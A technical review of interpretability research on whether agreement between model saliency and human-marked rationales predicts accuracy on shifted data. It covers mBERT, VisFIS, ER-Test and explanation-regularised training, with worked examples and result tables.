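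Training mBERT on all three languages instead of only English lowered its agreement with people on English, but not its accuracy. Both versions were 81.5 per cent accurate on English, but the SHAP AUC was 0.687 for the English-only model and 0.650 for the one trained on all three languages.

The researchers also tested whether a word's saliency score predicts whether a person marked it. They fitted a logistic regression on 200 sentences and tested it on the other 50. With the original LIME scores for mBERT, the regression classified 70.0 per cent of English words correctly, only slightly more than the 67.7 per cent expected from labelling every word unmarked. Rescaling the scores within each sentence, to make them comparable between sentences, raised its accuracy to 73.8 per cent.

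The study reports very weak correlations between accuracy and agreement, with Pearson coefficients of 0.09 for AUC and 0.15 for RBO. The paper indicates that these correlations are statistically significant, which normally requires hundreds or thousands of data points when correlations are this small. They were therefore probably computed over single sentences. If so, they show that agreement is only slightly higher where the model is right, but not how agreement differs between more and less accurate models.

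Accuracy and AUC are more strongly correlated in the study's averages for the 24 combinations of model, training language and test language, at 0.35 with SHAP and 0.57 with LIME. Much of this correlation comes from the two combinations with the lowest accuracies, mBERT trained on English or on Italian and tested on Danish. Without them, the correlations fall to about 0.15 and 0.23.

### Comparing whole models by their average agreement

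Bang and colleagues compare models using a score they call explanation alignment, which is the agreement on each input averaged over the dataset. One of their metrics for agreement is the intersection-over-union of the salient region and the region a person would use. The other, the Pointing Game, checks whether the most salient point lies inside the human region. All their data are images, so the results apply to text only by analogy.

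In one experiment, researchers trained three copies of a network to detect smiles in photographs of faces. The copies were 93, 92 and 93 per cent accurate, but their most salient point lay on the mouth in 84.0, 0.2 and 39.0 per cent of pictures. The second copy relied more on the nose area, where its most salient point fell 54 per cent of the time. It looks badly wrong if the human rationale is the mouth alone, but all three copies score above 99 per cent if the rationale is all the skin of the face. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in saliency, but whether a difference counts as a fault depends on which evidence the researcher accepts.

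They also scored 195 published models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the boxes that annotators drew around the objects. The two metrics ranked the models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The size of the scores depended much more on the saliency method. Intersection-over-union ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, a method for networks with convolutional layers.

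When saliency was computed with plain gradients, transformers scored lower than convolutional networks. Bang and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that transformers divide images into square patches, which makes their saliency blocky, and they warn that scores from different architectures are not directly comparable. The same caution applies when comparing BERT with a CNN on text, since a difference in agreement may come from how the saliency method works on each network.

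### Expert evidence in ecological papers

Agreement can be poor when the texts are long and recognizing the evidence requires expertise. For *Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) collected 436 papers on invasive species. Experts had assigned each species' impact to one of six categories and quoted the sentences that supported their decision. Brinner and Zarrieß trained PubMedBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, to predict the category.

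They then scored each sentence in two ways. An importance score measured how much the classifier's output changed when they removed the sentence. An entropy score measured how decisively the classifier chose a category from the sentence alone. They trained a selector model to predict each kind of score and compared its ranking of sentences in new papers with the experts' evidence.

| What the selector learned from | nDCG against expert evidence |
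|---|---|
| Expert evidence | 0.541 |
| Ratings by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 |
| Entropy scores | 0.362 |
| Importance scores | 0.344 |
| Random ranking | 0.299 |

When the scores are rescaled for chance, the two rankings based on the classifier get 0.09 and 0.06. Even the selector that learned from the experts gets only 0.35. Brinner and Zarrieß think this may be because the many people who wrote the assessments chose inconsistently.

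The low scores don't establish that the classifier used irrelevant sentences. The researchers had withheld the species' name to keep the classifier from memorising each species' category. A sentence about another species in the same paper could therefore serve as good evidence for the classifier but not for the experts. The classifier was also weak, with a macro-F1 of 0.425, and the selectors only approximated its scores, which probably added more errors.

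### Large language models

Instead of computing a large language model's saliency, researchers can ask the model to point out the evidence. Brinner and Zarrieß gave Llama 3.1 8B the official guidelines for the impact categories and had it rate each sentence as not useful, slightly useful or highly useful. A selector trained on these ratings reproduced them very well in new papers, with an nDCG of 0.911, but scored only 0.394 against the experts' evidence. Llama's ratings were therefore consistent but not close to the experts' choices.

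Asking a model which sentences are useful also doesn't show which sentences affect its answer. Llama's macro-F1 was 0.272 when it classified whole papers. It fell to 0.228 when Llama saw only the 15 sentences ranked highest by the selector trained on its own ratings, and was 0.234 with sentences from the selector trained on expert evidence. Llama scored 0.403 with sentences from the importance selector, which agreed least with the experts apart from random choice. The researchers suggest that a condensed list of harmful effects pushed Llama towards more severe categories. PubMedBERT, which they retrained on the selected sentences, did best with the expert-based selection, at 0.523. Selecting sentences that agree with human evidence can therefore help or hurt performance, depending on the model.

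The main difficulty with token saliency is faithfulness. Huang and Chan tested it on Llama and Mistral by blanking tokens at random, with probabilities that depended on their saliency. Earlier versions of this test kept more of the text for methods with higher average scores, so Huang and Chan adjusted the scores to make the expected share of text kept the same for every method. When they kept the high-scoring tokens of SST sentences, all eight saliency methods beat random scores on both models. When they removed those tokens, random scores beat all eight methods on one model and all but Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, on the other, where Grad-ELLM beat random by 0.315 to 0.312. High agreement between such saliency and human rationales would therefore be hard to interpret.

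Huang and Chan did not measure agreement with people, partly because they consider it hard to compare saliency spread over many words with saliency concentrated on a few. This is less of a problem for AP and AUC, which use only how the words rank by saliency. Their example of a negative review containing the phrase "very little positive" is a harder case. Grad-ELLM highlights the phrase, while other methods tend to pick out "positive" or nearby words. If a person marks the whole phrase, a method that highlights only "positive" gets partial credit for a word that, on its own, suggests the wrong label.

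### Agreement when the data change

Scoring existing models can show how far their agreement with people exceeds chance, which of two models agrees better under a given saliency method, and whether another method changes the ranking. It shows much less about how a model will behave on unfamiliar data. Atanasova and colleagues, for example, took their training and test texts from the same sources. The trilingual corpus does include a shift from one language to another, as in these results for mBERT trained on English.

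| Test language | Accuracy | AUC with SHAP | AUC with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 0.687 | 0.671 |
| Italian | 74.3% | 0.701 | 0.662 |
| Danish | 70.4% | 0.674 | 0.621 |

In Italian, accuracy fell by 7 points, while agreement rose slightly when measured with SHAP and fell slightly when measured with LIME. The model has the same English agreement score in both cases, so that score could not have predicted the different accuracy losses in Italian and Danish. At most, it could help predict which of several models will lose the least accuracy.

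Bang and colleagues found no correlation across their image models between agreement on ImageNet and performance on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. They suggest that agreement may not predict generalisation, or that CIFAR-100 images, which usually show a single object, are too simple to reveal a benefit. They trained a new classifier on each model's internal features, using one example per category, so the test measured how reusable the features were, not whether the original classifier stayed accurate. A direct test for text would need to measure many classifiers' agreement on the original data and their accuracy on shifted data.

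## Whether agreement predicts accuracy under shift across many models

Anyone with labelled test data can easily measure a classifier's ID accuracy, which already helps predict its accuracy on shifted data. Measuring agreement also requires human rationales and a saliency method, so it is worth doing only if agreement improves predictions of OOD accuracy that already use ID accuracy. To test this, researchers train many models and measure each one's ID accuracy, agreement on ID data, and OOD accuracy. They predict OOD accuracy first from ID accuracy alone and then from ID accuracy and agreement together, and compare the two sets of predictions on held-out models.

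### Why the test needs a control for ID accuracy

Suppose a researcher has trained four classifiers.

| Model | ID accuracy | Agreement | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.70 | 64% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.70 | 74% |
| 4 | 90% | 0.80 | 70% |

Agreement correlates with OOD accuracy at 0.66, but this is weak evidence that it predicts generalisation. Models 3 and 4 average higher than models 1 and 2 on all three measures, perhaps because they trained for longer, and ID accuracy alone correlates with OOD accuracy at 0.93. Between models with the same ID accuracy, agreement doesn't predict which does better on the shifted data. Model 2 has higher agreement than model 1 and scores 4 points higher, while model 4 has higher agreement than model 3 and scores 4 points lower.

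The partial correlation measures what is left of the link once ID accuracy has explained its share. With $A$ for agreement, $I$ for ID accuracy and $O$ for OOD accuracy,

$$r_{AO\cdot I}=\frac{r_{AO}-r_{AI}\,r_{IO}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AI}^2)(1-r_{IO}^2)}} .$$

Here $r_{AI}$ is 0.71, so the numerator is 0.66 − 0.71 × 0.93 and the partial correlation is zero. If models 3 and 4 swapped their OOD accuracies, ID accuracy would still correlate with OOD accuracy at 0.93, but the partial correlation would be 1, and agreement and ID accuracy together would predict OOD accuracy perfectly. The raw correlation between agreement and OOD accuracy is clearly positive in both cases (0.66 and 0.92), so it can't show whether agreement adds any predictive information beyond ID accuracy.

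### The VisFIS experiments

In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) ran this test on models that answer questions about images. An object detector draws a bounding box around each object it finds in an image. The model receives the question and each box as a list of numbers, then picks an answer from a fixed set. A saliency method scores each box, as it would score each token in text. Each box also has a reference score for how relevant it is to the question.

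| Dataset | Pictures | Source of the reference scores | Training questions | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | computer-generated scenes | exact outlines of the relevant objects | 83,000 | 71.4% | 36.8% |
| GQA-101k | everyday scenes | objects named in the program that generated the question | 101,000 | 51.8% | 31.8% |
| VQA-HAT | everyday scenes | areas that people unblurred with a mouse to answer | 36,000 | 37.5% | 28.8% |

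The accuracies are for UpDn, an attention-based model that the researchers trained from scratch on answers alone. They also tested LXMERT, a pretrained transformer, on CLEVR-XAI. Only VQA-HAT records where people looked. In the other two datasets, the "human" evidence comes from how the questions were built.

To create the shift, Ying and colleagues grouped questions by their first few words. They put a random 80 per cent of each group into either the ID or the OOD data and the rest into the other. They wanted to change the linguistic bias so that a model gains less from guessing answers that were common in training. The difficulty of the shift depends on the random split. On CLEVR-XAI, the same UpDn model scored 36.8 per cent on OOD data in the main experiments and between 50.4 and 58.8 per cent on three other random splits.

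Agreement is the Spearman correlation between the saliency scores and reference scores of the boxes in a picture, averaged over questions. For CLEVR-XAI and VQA-HAT, the saliency method keeps one box at a time, blanks the others and measures the effect on the predicted answer. For GQA, the method removes one box at a time instead. The researchers chose these methods because they did best on tests of faithfulness.

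The models differ in their random seed and in their training objective. The full method, called VisFIS, adds four terms to the usual loss for wrong answers:

$$L=\lambda_1 L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{sufficiency}}+\lambda_3 L_{\text{uncertainty}}+\lambda_4 L_{\text{alignment}}+\lambda_5 L_{\text{invariance}} .$$

The sufficiency term rewards correct answers when the model sees only the relevant boxes. The uncertainty term rewards an even spread of probability over all answers when the model sees only the irrelevant boxes. The alignment term rewards saliency that matches the reference scores, measured by cosine similarity, and the invariance term pushes the saliency of irrelevant boxes towards zero. Other models were trained with only some of these terms, or with none.

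Three of the objectives have corresponding test metrics, which Ying and colleagues call right-for-the-right-reason metrics. They are accuracy on the relevant boxes alone, confidence on the irrelevant boxes alone, and how often the answer stays the same when irrelevant boxes are added to the relevant ones.

### What the forecasts show

For UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, the researchers fitted each forecast on 90 models and tested it on 10 others, repeating this 10,000 times with different selections. In each of the other three settings, they fitted on 40 models and tested on the other 5. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual OOD accuracy. All the predictors come from ID data.

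| Predictors | UpDn, CLEVR-XAI, fitted models | UpDn, CLEVR-XAI, held-out models | UpDn, VQA-HAT, held-out | UpDn, GQA, held-out | LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.870 | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.898 |
| ID accuracy, agreement and faithfulness | 0.875 | 0.861 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| ID accuracy and right-for-the-right-reason metrics | 0.874 | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.875 | 0.859 |
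| ID accuracy and mean confidence | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.866 | 0.876 | 0.858 |
| All metrics | 0.925 | 0.891 | 0.816 | 0.832 | 0.768 |
| Accuracy on relevant boxes only | 0.278 | 0.333 | 0.627 | 0.584 | 0.553 |

In the main setting, adding agreement and faithfulness to ID accuracy changed the held-out correlation from 0.863 to 0.861, and adding the right-for-the-right-reason metrics lowered it to 0.852. Both additions improved the fit on the 90 models used to build the forecast, so the extra variables mostly fitted noise. The last row shows the same pattern as the four invented classifiers. On GQA, accuracy on relevant boxes has a correlation of 0.584 with OOD accuracy, but ID accuracy already contains most of that information.

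GQA is also the exception to the negative result, since agreement and faithfulness raised the held-out correlation there from 0.859 to 0.873. This is weak evidence of a real gain because there were only 45 models, with five in each test. The same metrics lowered the correlation for LXMERT by 0.015.

Other measures could still improve on ID accuracy as a predictor of OOD accuracy. The correlation of 0.863 between the two leaves about a quarter of the variance in OOD accuracy unexplained, and adding the model's mean confidence on ID data raised the correlation to 0.907. Confidence is not a dependable addition either, because it made the forecast worse for LXMERT.

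The table does not show the effect of agreement alone, because the forecast combines it with two measures of faithfulness. Adding a variable to a least-squares fit never makes it worse on the data used to fit it. So if the researchers used least squares, adding agreement alone could have raised the correlation on the fitted CLEVR-XAI models from 0.870 to at most 0.875.

### Agreement by itself

Ying and colleagues also publish average results for UpDn trained with eleven objectives on CLEVR-XAI, which allow a rough check of whether agreement alone predicts accuracy under shift. The table shows seven of the eleven objectives, with agreement multiplied by 100.

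| Training objective | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only (baseline) | 71.37 | 36.80 | 28.82 |
| Uncertainty | 71.30 | 38.34 | 8.56 |
| Invariance | 71.41 | 38.88 | 28.60 |
| Sufficiency | 71.87 | 40.91 | 16.27 |
| Alignment | 72.04 | 41.61 | 37.20 |
| Sufficiency and alignment | 72.42 | 41.63 | 35.73 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 72.82 | 43.78 | 22.67 |

VisFIS has the best OOD accuracy but lower agreement than the baseline, and the uncertainty objective alone improves OOD accuracy but lowers agreement to 8.56. Across all eleven averages, OOD accuracy has a correlation of 0.42 with agreement and 0.94 with ID accuracy. The partial correlation between agreement and OOD accuracy, controlling for ID accuracy, is 0.02. Eleven averages are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result matches the larger test across individual models. In that test, Ying and colleagues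 found a correlation of only 0.14 ± 0.19 between average agreement and accuracy, even without controlling for ID accuracy.

When the researchers kept only the boxes with the highest saliency, the baseline lost 34.66 points of confidence in its answer, whereas VisFIS lost none. By that test, the baseline's saliency is much less faithful, so its agreement of 28.82 is a poorer guide to what it relies on. But only VisFIS was trained on partly blanked pictures, so the baseline may have lost confidence because the input was unfamiliar. On the opposite test, which removes the most salient boxes, the baseline's saliency did better than that of VisFIS.

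### The link for single predictions

Agreement was much more informative about individual answers than about models. The researchers grouped 4 million ID and OOD predictions from UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI according to how faithful the saliency was for each question. Under the sufficiency test, keeping only the most salient boxes lowered the model's confidence by less than one percentage point in the best group and by at least 25 points in the worst.

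They then fitted a curve to each group to predict whether the answer was correct from how well the saliency agreed with the reference. With faithful saliency, the chance of a correct answer was about 90 per cent at maximal agreement and about 12.5 per cent at minimal agreement. With unfaithful saliency, agreement had essentially no relation to correctness. The pattern was similar on ID and OOD data, on the other two datasets and for LXMERT, though weaker in some settings. This directly supports treating faithfulness as a premise when inferring good reasoning from agreement.

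Agreement can be strongly linked to accuracy for single predictions but only weakly for whole models. Suppose models are right 90 per cent of the time when their saliency is faithful and agrees with the reference, 10 per cent when it is faithful and disagrees, and 50 per cent when it is unfaithful. One model has faithful, agreeing saliency on half the questions and unfaithful, disagreeing saliency on the other half, so its accuracy is 70 per cent. A second model has faithful saliency on every question and agrees with the reference on three quarters of them. Its accuracy is also 70 per cent, even though its saliency agrees with the reference more often.

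In the experiments, 51 per cent of the low-agreement predictions from models with the lowest average agreement fell into the worst group for faithfulness, and the models often got those questions right. In models with middling agreement, 85 per cent of the low-agreement predictions were in the best group, and low agreement usually meant a wrong answer.

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, combined faithfulness and agreement in one test. They count a prediction as well grounded if the answer stays the same when the model sees only the relevant objects and changes when it sees only the irrelevant ones. They trained six models on GQA-101k. The table shows their ratios of right to wrong answers, converted to percentages.

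| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Well grounded (ID) | OOD accuracy, well grounded | OOD accuracy, badly grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 51.4% | 30.8% | 17.5% | 44% | 30% |
| UpDn with HINT | 51.3% | 31.3% | 18.1% | 46% | 30% |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 53.3% | 33.4% | 25.1% | 46% | 32% |
| MAC | 52.1% | 31.3% | 15.4% | 44% | 31% |
| MMN | 52.3% | 36.5% | 18.7% | 55% | 36% |
| VLR | 55.6% | 56.4% | 37.6% | 68% | 51% |

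Under the shift, every model makes more errors on badly grounded predictions than on well-grounded ones, and for plain UpDn the gap widens from about 5 points on ID data to 13 on OOD data. But the share of well-grounded predictions does not reliably indicate which model is best. MMN, a transformer that breaks each question into steps, outperforms UpDn with VisFIS on OOD data although a smaller share of its predictions is well grounded. VLR leads in every column, but it is a symbolic system that hardly uses the typical answers to a question, so its advantage under this shift may come from its design. Six models are also too few to control for ID accuracy.

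A link between agreement and accuracy on individual questions could help flag doubtful answers, but only where someone has already identified the relevant evidence. For new data, a person who has identified the evidence will often know the answer too.

### Replacing the evidence with random scores

Agreement did not predict OOD accuracy, so the gains from VisFIS might have had nothing to do with the human evidence. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which such gains persisted when random scores replaced the evidence, so they also trained VisFIS on random scores. On CLEVR-XAI, its OOD accuracy fell from 43.8 to 33.3 per cent, below the 36.8 per cent of the model trained only on answers. Accuracy with random scores was also below the answer-only baseline on GQA and VQA-HAT, so the gain does depend on which boxes the evidence selects.

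In a further experiment, they randomised the evidence for one objective at a time.

| Objective with random evidence | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (VisFIS) | 72.82 | 43.78 |
| Invariance | 72.59 | 44.20 |
| Uncertainty | 72.51 | 41.87 |
| Alignment | 71.27 | 39.58 |
| Sufficiency | 69.93 | 36.70 |

Most of the drop comes from using random evidence in the sufficiency objective, which trains the model to answer from the relevant boxes alone and never computes saliency. Using random evidence in the alignment objective, which directly rewards agreement, lowers the score by 4.2 points. So human evidence can improve a model during training even though agreement with it is a poor way to compare trained models.

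### Ranking text models from a few target examples

Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, tested whether saliency predicts out-of-domain performance on text. They consider a developer who has several models with similar in-distribution accuracy and can label about ten examples from the new domain. The obvious way to choose a model is by accuracy on those examples. The developer can instead compute saliency on them and check how much each model relies on a shortcut known to fail in the new domain.

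One such shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is a run of words from the premise. "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor" contains "The manager knew the athlete" but does not entail it. Singhal and colleagues turn the saliency into a single number, called a factor, that is designed to be higher for models that rely more on the shortcut. In one example, they add up the saliency of the words in the shared run and get 0.31, 0.25 and −0.04 for three models. The model with the lowest total did best on the new data, and the model with the highest did worst.

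The researchers drew hundreds of random sets of ten examples and counted how often each method put a pair of models in the right order. Guessing would be right half the time. The models in the table all have the same architecture and differ mainly in how much target data was mixed into their training. MSGS is an artificial task in which the word "the" accompanies a grammatical feature in the training data but not in the test data. PAWS contains sentence pairs with swapped words, and HANS contains entailment pairs that expose models' use of shortcuts.

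| Test set | Accuracy on the ten examples | Best factor designed for the set | General-purpose factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSGS, irregular past verb | 90.9% | 92.8% | – |
| MSGS, main verb in -ing | 94.5% | 94.9% | – |
| MSGS, adjective | 89.9% | 93.5% | – |
| PAWS | 88.7% | 91.4% | 57–74% |
| HANS, run of words | 90.6% | 91.3% | 50–69% |
| HANS, complete clause | 81.6% | 87.1% | 51–75% |

The best factors beat accuracy by 0.4 to 5.5 points, but a developer would have to know in advance which factor to use. Factors that did not target the relevant shortcut were much worse than accuracy, as was a second factor designed for PAWS, at 76.2 per cent. Saliency helped most when models were nearly equal. For two MSGS models with true accuracies of 95 and 98 per cent, selecting by the factor always identified the better one, while selecting by accuracy did so only 58 per cent of the time. If their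 errors are independent, both models get all ten examples right about half the time, in which case accuracy cannot separate them.

The factors were less dependable across architectures. On PAWS, one general factor nearly always ranked RoBERTa below two other transformers, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. This ranking was correct for a RoBERTa model with 69.7 per cent OOD accuracy but wrong for another with 82.9 per cent, so the factor reflected the architecture. This further supports Bang and colleagues' warning about comparing saliency across different kinds of network.

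These results bear on agreement only indirectly, because the factors measure reliance on known bad heuristics rather than on evidence that people marked. MSGS comes closest to a test of agreement. Its factor measures how little saliency falls on and around the word that carries the grammatical feature, so models that use the right evidence rank best. But the dataset's designers define that evidence by a rule, and the researchers measured saliency on labelled target examples, which should be unnecessary if agreement is measured on ID data.

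### Later tests

A limited search found no study that tests whether agreement with human text rationales predicts accuracy under shift across many language models from 2025 or 2026 while controlling for in-distribution accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues found no correlation between sentiment classifiers' reliance on human-marked tokens and their out-of-distribution performance.

*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) provides a smaller piece of evidence from text, with two versions of a DistilBERT classifier trained on HateXplain and tested on HatEval, a set of hateful tweets with a different distribution. Compared with ordinary training, one version gained about 1.1 per cent in agreement and 0.47 per cent in OOD performance, and lost 0.8 per cent in ID accuracy. The other gained 0.97 per cent in agreement and 1.32 per cent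 in OOD performance, and lost 3.64 per cent in ID accuracy. Both versions improved on the baseline in agreement and OOD performance, but choosing between them by agreement or ID accuracy would have selected the one with the smaller OOD gain.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied a case in which ID accuracy can't help predict OOD behaviour. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could reach perfect accuracy on the training data by checking either that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that its brackets nest properly. The OOD strings, such as "))((", have equal numbers but do not nest. Every model had an ID accuracy of at least 99 per cent, yet some labelled nearly all the OOD strings by one rule and some by the other.

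Models were more likely to apply the nesting rule to OOD strings if, on ID data, at least one of their attention components consistently separated positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones from other positions. A similar pattern predicted the behaviour of 79 models that turned English statements into questions. Internal measurements on ID data can therefore provide information about generalisation that ID accuracy does not, at least on artificial tasks where researchers know which two rules to look for.

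One complication in using saliency for this purpose is that the predictive attention pattern did not have to be faithful. When Li and colleagues forced the attention to be uniform, models with the most common version of the pattern got better at applying the nesting rule, so the pattern was interfering with the rule it predicted. Ying and colleagues found that agreement was informative about single answers only when saliency was faithful, but a measurement can apparently predict how models differ without explaining how any of them works.

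Second, a few single-layer models labelled OOD strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on ID data, where it mislabels half the negative examples. Li and colleagues suggest that the models kept the rule from early training and suppressed it only on familiar input. Measuring agreement on ID data would miss a shortcut like this, even if the saliency were faithful.

### From images to text

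CLEVR-XAI is a more favorable test of agreement than text in one respect, because its evidence comes from exact outlines of the relevant objects. Carton and colleagues showed that human rationales for text can omit words needed to support the label. Random errors in the reference make agreement scores noisier, which usually weakens their correlation with other measures. If agreement with nearly exact evidence doesn't improve a forecast, agreement with error-prone human rationales is unlikely to do so under similar conditions.

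But agreement could be a better predictor for text. The shift in the VisFIS experiments targets what models learn from the wording of questions, while the researchers computed agreement only over the boxes in the picture. A model could assign high saliency to the right object and still rely on the answer that the question's first words suggest, without lowering agreement. In a film review, a shortcut such as the director's name is one of the scored tokens. Relying on it takes saliency away from the human rationale, so agreement is more likely to reveal it.

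Text also makes agreement harder to interpret. Deleting "not" from a sentence changes what the remaining words mean, whereas blanking one box in an image leaves the other objects unchanged. A model can also use all the right words but combine them wrongly. Questions about images can raise the same problem, for example when they require comparing two objects, but many require only the colour or shape of one.

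ID accuracy may also be a less useful baseline for text classifiers. Among the eleven objectives, a one-point difference in ID accuracy went with a difference of about four points in OOD accuracy, so small differences in ID accuracy were highly informative. Pretrained text classifiers with nearly identical ID accuracy would leave more of the variation in OOD accuracy for agreement to explain, as the bracket models did. To test this, researchers would need many text classifiers with similar ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy, and rationales that cover the words the classifiers use as shortcuts.

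## Experiments that train models to agree with people

Researchers can vary agreement directly by adding a term to the training loss that penalises disagreement with human rationales, then comparing the resulting model with one trained on labels alone. This technique, called explanation regularisation, has produced the strongest evidence in favour of agreement. The alignment term in VisFIS is an example for images, but most of the experiments use text.

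### The joint loss and one training step

The model minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{explanation}} .$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second term grows with the mismatch between the model's saliency and the human rationale, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Suppose the saliency scores are attention weights, which sum to 1, and the human marks are converted into a target that also sums to 1. One training step on the review "Another Spielberg film. The romance was enchanting." might begin like this.

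| Token | Another | Spielberg | film | The | romance | was | enchanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Squared difference | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.069 | 0.014 |

The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, so the classification loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. The squared differences add up to an explanation loss of about 0.11. With $\lambda = 1$ the total is 0.16, and the software adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. The model already predicts the label well, so the label produces little correction on this review, but the human marks still produce a sizeable one.

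Nearly two thirds of the explanation loss comes from "was", so most of that correction has little to do with the director's name. The explanation term shifts attention to "romance" and "was", taking much more of it from "enchanting" than from "Spielberg". The model uses the human marks only in training and classifies new reviews from the text alone.

The idea of putting explanations into the loss is usually traced to *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which penalised large input gradients on features that people had marked as irrelevant. Later work on text often rewards saliency on words that people marked as relevant instead.

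### Small, reliable gains on entailment

For *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs from e-SNLI. They supervised only the last-layer attention of BERT's classification token, the token whose final representation the classifier uses. That layer has twelve attention heads, each with its own set of weights. They supervised each head separately to see which benefited most, then chose the best three.

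They tested the trained models on the standard SNLI test set and several others. SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test pairs that a model misclassifies when given only the hypothesis. ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models. The table gives mean accuracy over 25 random seeds, and the last column shows each change as a share of the original errors.

| Test set | Labels only | With supervised attention | Change | Errors removed |
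|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 | 3.9% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 | 3.8% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 | 3.3% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 | 3.1% |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 | 3.7% |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 | −0.6% |

The gains on SNLI and SNLI-hard have p-values below $10^{-8}$, so they are very unlikely to come from the choice of random seeds. If the significance test treated the runs as independent samples, SNLI accuracy varied between seeds by a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points, half the size of the gain. The HANS result is less certain because it is significant on its own but not after correction for testing seven datasets. This implies a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points between seeds, so a single supervised model could easily do worse on HANS than a single ordinary one.

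Supervision removed 3 to 4 per cent of the errors on every test set except ANLI, in-distribution or not. The supervised models therefore seem slightly better at entailment in general, with no particular resistance to distribution shift.

Human explanations used in other ways don't always improve out-of-distribution performance. Stacey and colleagues also tested a pipeline that generates written explanations before classifying and has four times as many parameters. It gained 1.02 points on SNLI but lost 0.85 on MultiNLI. Their own method improved DeBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, by only 0.10 points on SNLI.

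### Larger and less certain gains in ER-Test

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared many versions of the explanation loss under three kinds of test. They used BigBird, a transformer for long texts, with three seeds per setting. They trained separate models for sentiment on SST and entailment on e-SNLI.

They combined three sources of saliency with six ways of measuring the mismatch. The sources were gradient times input, last-layer attention, and UNIREX, a method that trains a model to produce the saliency scores. One measure, mean absolute error (MAE), averages the gaps between saliency and the human marks. Another, order loss, penalises a marked token only if it scores below the highest unmarked one. In the Spielberg review, it would penalise only "was", which scores below "Spielberg".

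The first kind of test used datasets the models had not seen. The table shows accuracy, or macro-F1 for MultiNLI, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Saliency and mismatch measure | SST (ID) | Amazon | Yelp | Movie Reviews | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
| Gradient times input, MAE | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
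| Gradient times input, order | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 89.5 ± 2.7 | 88.0 ± 6.4 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 55.3 ± 3.6 |
| Attention, MAE | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 50.3 ± 3.1 |
| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 86.4 ± 3.6 | 83.6 ± 6.4 | 74.7 ± 14.5 | 40.9 ± 1.2 |

Accuracy on SST hardly changes, while out-of-distribution results range from clear improvement to serious harm. Mean absolute error (MAE) did best overall on sentiment. Joshi and colleagues suggest that MAE lets the model weight marked words unequally, whereas order loss gives too weak a signal. But with gradient times input, order loss was the best choice on MultiNLI and the worst on all three unseen sentiment datasets. This is a problem for the claim about agreement, because order loss reaches zero exactly when AP and AUC are perfect, with every marked token ranked above every unmarked one.

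The gains look less certain given the variation between seeds. Joshi and colleagues report significant OOD improvements for several settings, including gradient times input with MAE. Applying their test, a one-sided Welch's t-test, to the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the nine-point gain on MultiNLI. None of the sentiment gains is significant at the 0.05 level, mainly because the label-only models vary so much. Their standard deviation on Movie Reviews is 6.8 points. Regularisation with MAE reduced that to 1.3 or 2.0, so it may have helped mostly by preventing bad runs.

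The second kind of test used contrast sets, in which people or programs edit a text, often so that its label changes. A model is consistent on a text if it classifies the original and all its edited versions correctly. On IMDB reviews, training with gradient times input and MAE raised consistency from 73.9 to 81.5 per cent; the label-only models had a standard deviation of 4.6. On an entailment set, the same training raised accuracy on the edited pairs from 43.7 to 52.0 per cent, but consistency only from 16.8 to 17.5 per cent. The model did not get better at following how an edit changes the answer, perhaps because it used more relevant words but did not combine them better.

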